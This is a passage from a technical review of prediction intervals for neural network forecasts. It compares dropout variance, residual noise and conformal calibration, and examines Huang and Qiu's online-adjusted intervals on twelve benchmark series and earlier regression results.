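A constant width does as well as a varying one when errors are similar in size everywhere, or when the forecaster has no measure that tracks how their size changes. It also takes less computation, because each new forecast needs only one pass. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) identifies the repeated passes for each new forecast as the main computational burden of dropout-scaled intervals.

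### The case for the variance sum

The uncalibrated sum V + R needs held-out data only to estimate R. The ratio method needs additional held-out observations for its guarantee to hold exactly, and with a short monthly series, those observations may be more useful for training.

When the errors are normal, using the normal quantile also gives a more precise estimate of the interval's width from few errors. With 200 independent errors, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by 5%. An empirical multiplier is typically off by about 7% for a 95% interval and 9% for a 99% interval, because it depends mainly on the few errors near the chosen rank.

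Adding the dropout variance V and the residual noise variance R also lets the forecaster see how much each contributes. If V is 9 and R is 16, the forecaster can attribute 36% of the variance to the model and consider collecting more data. A learned multiplier of 2.3 shows that the intervals were too narrow, but not whether V or R was too small.

The split between V and R is useful only if V measures model uncertainty and R measures noise, which was often not true in the earlier cases. A forecaster who collects more data because V is 36% of the total may find that neither V nor the errors fall. Without calibration, the same faults also give the interval the wrong coverage.

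*CREDO* (2026) describes a method that calibrates the whole interval and still divides its width into a noise part and a model part. In its example, the model part is largest near an abrupt change in the data and at the edges of the data's range.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, learn a separate factor for each part. Their interval extends from the forecast by

γ₁ × noise width + γ₂ × model width.

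For each candidate ratio of γ₂ to γ₁, they find the smallest γ₁ that gives the target coverage on held-out data, then choose the ratio with the lowest pinball loss. If the model width is unrelated to the errors, the search can set γ₂ close to zero, which a single multiplier on η cannot do. Chen and colleagues' β had a similar purpose but rescaled only R and left z at its normal value.

On 17 data sets, Azizi and colleagues' intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those from the two parts calibrated individually. They measured model uncertainty with ensembles, not dropout, so the size of the gain may differ with dropout. In their main experiments, they also used the same held-out data to choose the ratio and to set the coverage, which weakens the formal guarantee. Splitting the data between these two steps gives a stronger guarantee but leaves fewer cases for each.

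## Twelve benchmark series forecast by recent models

A multiplier learned from past errors fits future errors only if their size stays about the same. Huang and Qiu (2025), in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, tested intervals that change width after every outcome on twelve common forecasting benchmarks. For comparison, they also built dropout intervals without a noise term from the same networks.

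### The data and the networks

Four of the data sets, labelled PEMS, record road traffic in California every five minutes. Another four, labelled ETT, record seven quantities at power transformers, either hourly or every 15 minutes. The other four cover 21 weather measurements at one station in 2020, the output of 137 solar plants, the electricity use of 321 clients, and road occupancy at 862 sensors around San Francisco.

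Huang and Qiu used iTransformer, Leddam and SOFTS, three networks published in 2024. All three model relations between variables, and iTransformer treats each variable's recent history as a single input. Each network forecast the next 96 steps of every variable from the previous 96, which is 8 hours for the PEMS data, 16 hours for weather and solar power, and four days for the hourly series. The target coverage was 90%.

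### Dropout quantiles without a noise term

Huang and Qiu built the dropout intervals by running each network 100 times at a dropout rate of 30% and taking the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outputs. The table's results are averages over the three networks. The calibrated widths come from their own method, which covered 87.3% to 89.8% of outcomes. Widths are in the networks' scaled units, normally standard deviations of each variable.

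| Data set | Dropout coverage | Dropout width | Calibrated width | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 24% | 0.13 | 1.06 | 8.1 |
| Electricity | 32% | 0.20 | 1.05 | 5.2 |
| Solar | 50% | 0.20 | 1.05 | 5.2 |
| Traffic | 53% | 0.28 | 1.05 | 3.7 |
| ETTh1 | 26% | 0.27 | 1.68 | 6.3 |
| ETTh2 | 23% | 0.17 | 1.19 | 6.9 |
| ETTm1 | 32% | 0.33 | 1.62 | 4.9 |
| ETTm2 | 28% | 0.17 | 1.11 | 6.4 |
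| PEMS03 | 32% | 0.28 | 1.18 | 4.2 |
| PEMS04 | 34% | 0.30 | 1.20 | 4.0 |
| PEMS07 | 42% | 0.30 | 1.08 | 3.5 |
| PEMS08 | 37% | 0.30 | 1.14 | 3.8 |

For individual networks, coverage ranged from 19.0% (iTransformer on ETTh2) to 59.7% (Leddam on traffic). The lowest coverage for a single variable was 0.4%, for a PEMS07 series forecast by iTransformer. On weather, iTransformer's calibrated intervals were about seven times as wide as its dropout intervals (1.061 versus 0.144).

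Huang and Qiu left out R, so these results do not refute the sum V + R, but they do show how much of the variance R would have to supply. If the dropout outputs are roughly normal, the width of a 90% interval is proportional to the standard deviation, so V's share of the required variance is one divided by the square of the ratio in the last column. That share is 8% for PEMS07 and 1.5% for weather, which leaves 92% and 98.5% for R. At Uber, by contrast, dropout without R covered 91% of outcomes against a target of 95%.

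V is so small that R alone would give nearly the same interval as V + R. Even on PEMS07, if R already matched the whole error, adding V would raise the coverage of a 90% interval only to about 91%.

A rough calculation suggests that an interval combining dropout variance and residual noise would not have been too narrow for weather. *Weekly post 1* (2025), a blog post that reproduces iTransformer's results with slightly different settings, reports a mean squared error of 0.176 on the weather test data. The dropout width of 0.144 implies a V of (0.144/3.29)² ≈ 0.002. Using the mean squared error as R gives η = √(0.002 + 0.176) ≈ 0.42 and a 90% interval 1.39 wide, about 30% wider than the calibrated one. Heavy-tailed errors, which inflate R, probably explain the difference.

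Huang and Qiu also retrained the networks to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcome directly, so that the intervals included noise. Coverage was then between 75.9% and 90.4%. On the weather series, iTransformer's coverage rose from 19.9% to 76.3%. Leaving out the noise therefore explains most, but not all, of the dropout intervals' shortfall from 90% on these series.

The solar result also shows that coverage is a poor guide to how much wider the intervals need to be. With SOFTS, dropout intervals covered 55.3% of outcomes, although they were only about a sixth as wide as the calibrated ones. If the errors had been normally distributed with constant variance, intervals that narrow would have covered about 22%. Coverage was probably higher because many night-time errors were tiny, so even a very narrow interval would contain the outcome.

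### Dropout rates in training and testing

Huang and Qiu do not state the dropout rate they used in training. They fixed the number of layers and features and left the remaining settings at the defaults in each network's published code. *Weekly post 1* lists iTransformer's default dropout rate as 10%, so they probably trained it at 10% and tested it at 30%.

The higher dropout rate should have widened the intervals. In the toy network of the first section, V is proportional to d/(1 − d), which is 0.11 at a rate of 10% and 0.43 at 30%. By that formula, testing at the training rate of 10% would have cut V by a factor of 3.9 and the interval width by about half. If the errors were normal, iTransformer's coverage on weather would have fallen from 20% to about 10%.

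The mismatch could also have lowered coverage by moving the whole interval away from the outcome, because a network trained with a tenth of its units missing may forecast worse when nearly a third are missing. Huang and Qiu did not report the accuracy of the dropout forecasts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Earlier results on nine regression data sets

Researchers had already found low coverage from dropout quantiles in older and smaller networks. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, tested several methods on nine regression data sets, most of which were not time series. They chose the settings with the lowest validation error for each network, ran 200 dropout passes and took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the interval's limits. Coverage ranged from 35.7% to 92.1% and averaged 60%, against a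 target of 95%.

The table compares dropout with a Gaussian process on four of the nine. Widths are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Data set | Dropout coverage | Dropout width | Gaussian process coverage | Gaussian process width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 35.7% | 0.78 | 94.7% | 3.16 |
| Power plant output | 43.2% | 0.34 | 96.1% | 0.98 |
| Concrete strength | 72.8% | 1.03 | 96.7% | 2.00 |
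| Naval propulsion | 92.1% | 1.16 | 99.9% | 0.34 |

Wine scores vary a great deal among wines with similar measurements, so an interval that leaves out noise misses most of the scores. On the naval data, which are almost free of noise, the dropout interval was more than three times as wide as the Gaussian process interval but still had lower coverage. The dropout network must therefore have forecast much less accurately than the Gaussian process. Adding R would have raised the dropout interval's coverage but made it even wider.

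Kompa and colleagues conclude that dropout and ensembles gave overconfident intervals. Their ensembles of 40 networks had an average coverage of 63%, close to dropout's 60%. Both methods used quantiles of network outputs, which left out the noise, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether either one measures model uncertainty well.

Dropping units only in the last layer reduced coverage further, to between 9% and 27%. As with Uber's encoder, the spread depended heavily on where the researchers applied dropout.

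### Adjusting the width after each outcome

Huang and Qiu's method has two parts. First, they train a small network on the validation period to predict a separate 90% quantile of the absolute error for each variable and each of the 96 steps. Its inputs are the features the forecasting network computes just before its final layer, so the predicted width can differ between a night that is easy to forecast and an afternoon that is hard to forecast.

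The second part corrects this width as outcomes arrive. The interval is

forecast ± (q + a),

where q is the predicted quantile and a is a correction that starts at zero. For a target coverage of 1 − α and a step size γ, the rule is:

1. If the outcome falls outside the interval, add γ(1 − α) to a.
2. If it falls inside, subtract γα from a.

The pseudocode in the paper has a sign error that would widen the interval after a hit, but the equations in the text and the proof use the rule above.

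Suppose a bakery wants 90% coverage, starts with a half-width of 8 loaves and sets γ to 1 loaf. Each miss adds 0.9 loaves to the half-width and each hit removes 0.1. On the first day, the forecast is 100 and sales are 112, outside the interval of 92 to 108, so the half-width rises to 8.9. The next day's forecast is also 100 and sales are 105, so the half-width falls to 8.8. Eight more hits bring it back to 8. The width is stable when there are nine hits for every miss, which is 90% coverage.

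The step size determines how fast the interval responds. Suppose the half-width is 8.2 loaves, which is right for normal errors with a standard deviation of 5, and the standard deviation then doubles. Coverage drops to 59%, and the half-width grows by about 0.3 loaves a day at first, then more slowly as coverage recovers. Reaching 85% coverage takes roughly seven weeks. A step size γ of 3 loaves would shorten this to a little over two weeks, but every miss would then add 2.7 loaves to the half-width, even when the standard deviation had not changed.

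For forecasts several steps ahead, the rule can correct for a change only after the outcome is known. For a 96-step weather forecast, this delay is at least 16 hours.

Unlike the guarantee for ordinary conformal calibration, the guarantee for this rule does not require exchangeable data. Huang and Qiu prove that, for each variable and forecast step j, average coverage over T forecasts differs from the target by at most

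2 × [(M + γ)/(Tγ) + (j + 1)/T],

where M is an upper limit on the errors and the predicted quantiles. The bound shrinks as T grows, but it is loose over a test period of ordinary length. Huang and Qiu set γ to 0.002, and *Weekly post 1* lists 10,444 test forecasts for weather. Even if no error exceeded 1, the bound for the 96th step would be 11 percentage points.

### Fixed and adjusted widths

Huang and Qiu also ran the method with the learned widths frozen after the validation period to measure the effect of the adjustments. The table also includes their results for ordinary conformal calibration, which takes a 90% quantile of the validation errors and never updates it. All figures are averages over the three networks.

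| Data set | Validation quantile, fixed | Learned widths, frozen | Learned widths, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 94.2% | 79.5% | 89.3% |
| Electricity | 86.2% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| Solar | 87.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Traffic | 88.1% | 84.6% | 88.6% |
| ETTh1 | 94.3% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| ETTh2 | 91.0% | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| ETTm1 | 92.8% | 81.8% | 89.4% |
| ETTm2 | 87.6% | 81.5% | 88.9% |
| PEMS03 | 85.3% | 81.6% | 88.7% |
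| PEMS04 | 88.7% | 84.9% | 88.9% |
| PEMS07 | 90.2% | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| PEMS08 | 88.9% | 83.9% | 88.7% |

Adjusting the widths raised coverage on every data set, by 9.8 percentage points on weather and 1.1 on solar. Huang and Qiu attribute the lower coverage with frozen widths to changes in the data after the validation period, and suggest that the solar data changed relatively little.

Such changes, often called drift, are probably not the whole explanation. On weather, the fixed validation quantile covered 94.2% of the same outcomes, so errors were generally smaller in the test period than in the validation period. Drift of that kind should make frozen intervals too wide, but the frozen learned widths were too narrow on all twelve data sets, which suggests that the small network overfitted the validation errors. Huang and Qiu stopped its training when the loss stopped falling on a randomly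 chosen fifth of the validation forecasts. Neighbouring forecasts share almost all their data, so that fifth contained near-copies of the training cases and was a poor check for overfitting.

The learned widths still helped keep the intervals narrow. When Huang and Qiu kept the adjustments but replaced the learned widths with the validation quantile, coverage stayed close to 90%, but the intervals became 7% wider on weather and 42% wider on solar.

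### When R describes an earlier period

The fixed validation quantile is the closest analogue to R in this study, because both summarise held-out errors from one past period. Its coverage roughly measures how much the errors changed between the validation and test periods. If the errors are normally distributed, coverage of 85.3% on PEMS03 means that they were 13% larger in the test period, and coverage of 94.3% on ETTh1 means that they were 14% smaller. An R estimated from the validation period would then have been about 22% too small for PEMS03 and 34% too large for ETTh1.

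Adding V to R would hardly have helped on PEMS03. The dropout intervals there were about a quarter as wide as the calibrated ones, so V was about 6% of the required variance and would have made up only part of R's shortfall.

A forecaster can recompute R from recent errors, but using fewer of them makes R respond faster at the expense of precision. With 100 independent normal errors, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by 7%, but errors in multi-step forecasts are not independent. *Online Conformal Inference for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* shows that even the errors of optimal forecasts h steps ahead can be correlated when they are up to h − 1 steps apart. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, 100 consecutive errors may therefore contain little more information than one or two independent ones.

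The adjustment rule also works with the sum if the forecaster replaces the learned quantile q with zη and adds the correction a. This keeps any extra width that V adds on unusual days and corrects average coverage over time, but quiet and noisy days get the same correction.

### Coverage of individual variables

Coverage of individual variables was sometimes far below the average. The table shows coverage over all variables and for the worst variable. Each worst-variable figure is the average of the three networks' lowest single-variable coverages.

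| Data set | Fixed quantile, all | Fixed quantile, worst | Adjusted, all | Adjusted, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 94.2% | 85.0% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
| Electricity | 86.2% | 34.3% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| PEMS03 | 85.3% | 46.5% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| PEMS07 | 90.2% | 27.6% | 89.6% | 80.5% |

On PEMS07, the fixed quantile's average coverage was almost exactly right, but with iTransformer it covered only 18.0% of outcomes in the worst variable. If one of the 321 electricity clients had 25% coverage instead of 90%, overall coverage would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

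Adjusting the widths helped the worst variables most because each variable has its own correction. But γ is the same for all of them, so if a variable's errors grow a lot, its intervals take many steps to become wide enough. On PEMS08, the worst variable still had only 77.6% coverage after adjustment. Raising γ speeds up the correction but widens the intervals. On ETTh2, raising it from 0.002 to 0.01 brought average coverage from 87.3% to an acceptable level, with intervals about 13% wider.

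Coverage also varied over time. Huang and Qiu measured it in successive windows of 100 steps and averaged the absolute deviations from 90%. With adjusted widths, the average deviation ranged from 5.5 percentage points on traffic to 10.5 on weather. If misses were independent, it would be about 2.4 points at most. The rule widens an interval only after misses, so coverage can be low at the start of a difficult period and too high after it ends.
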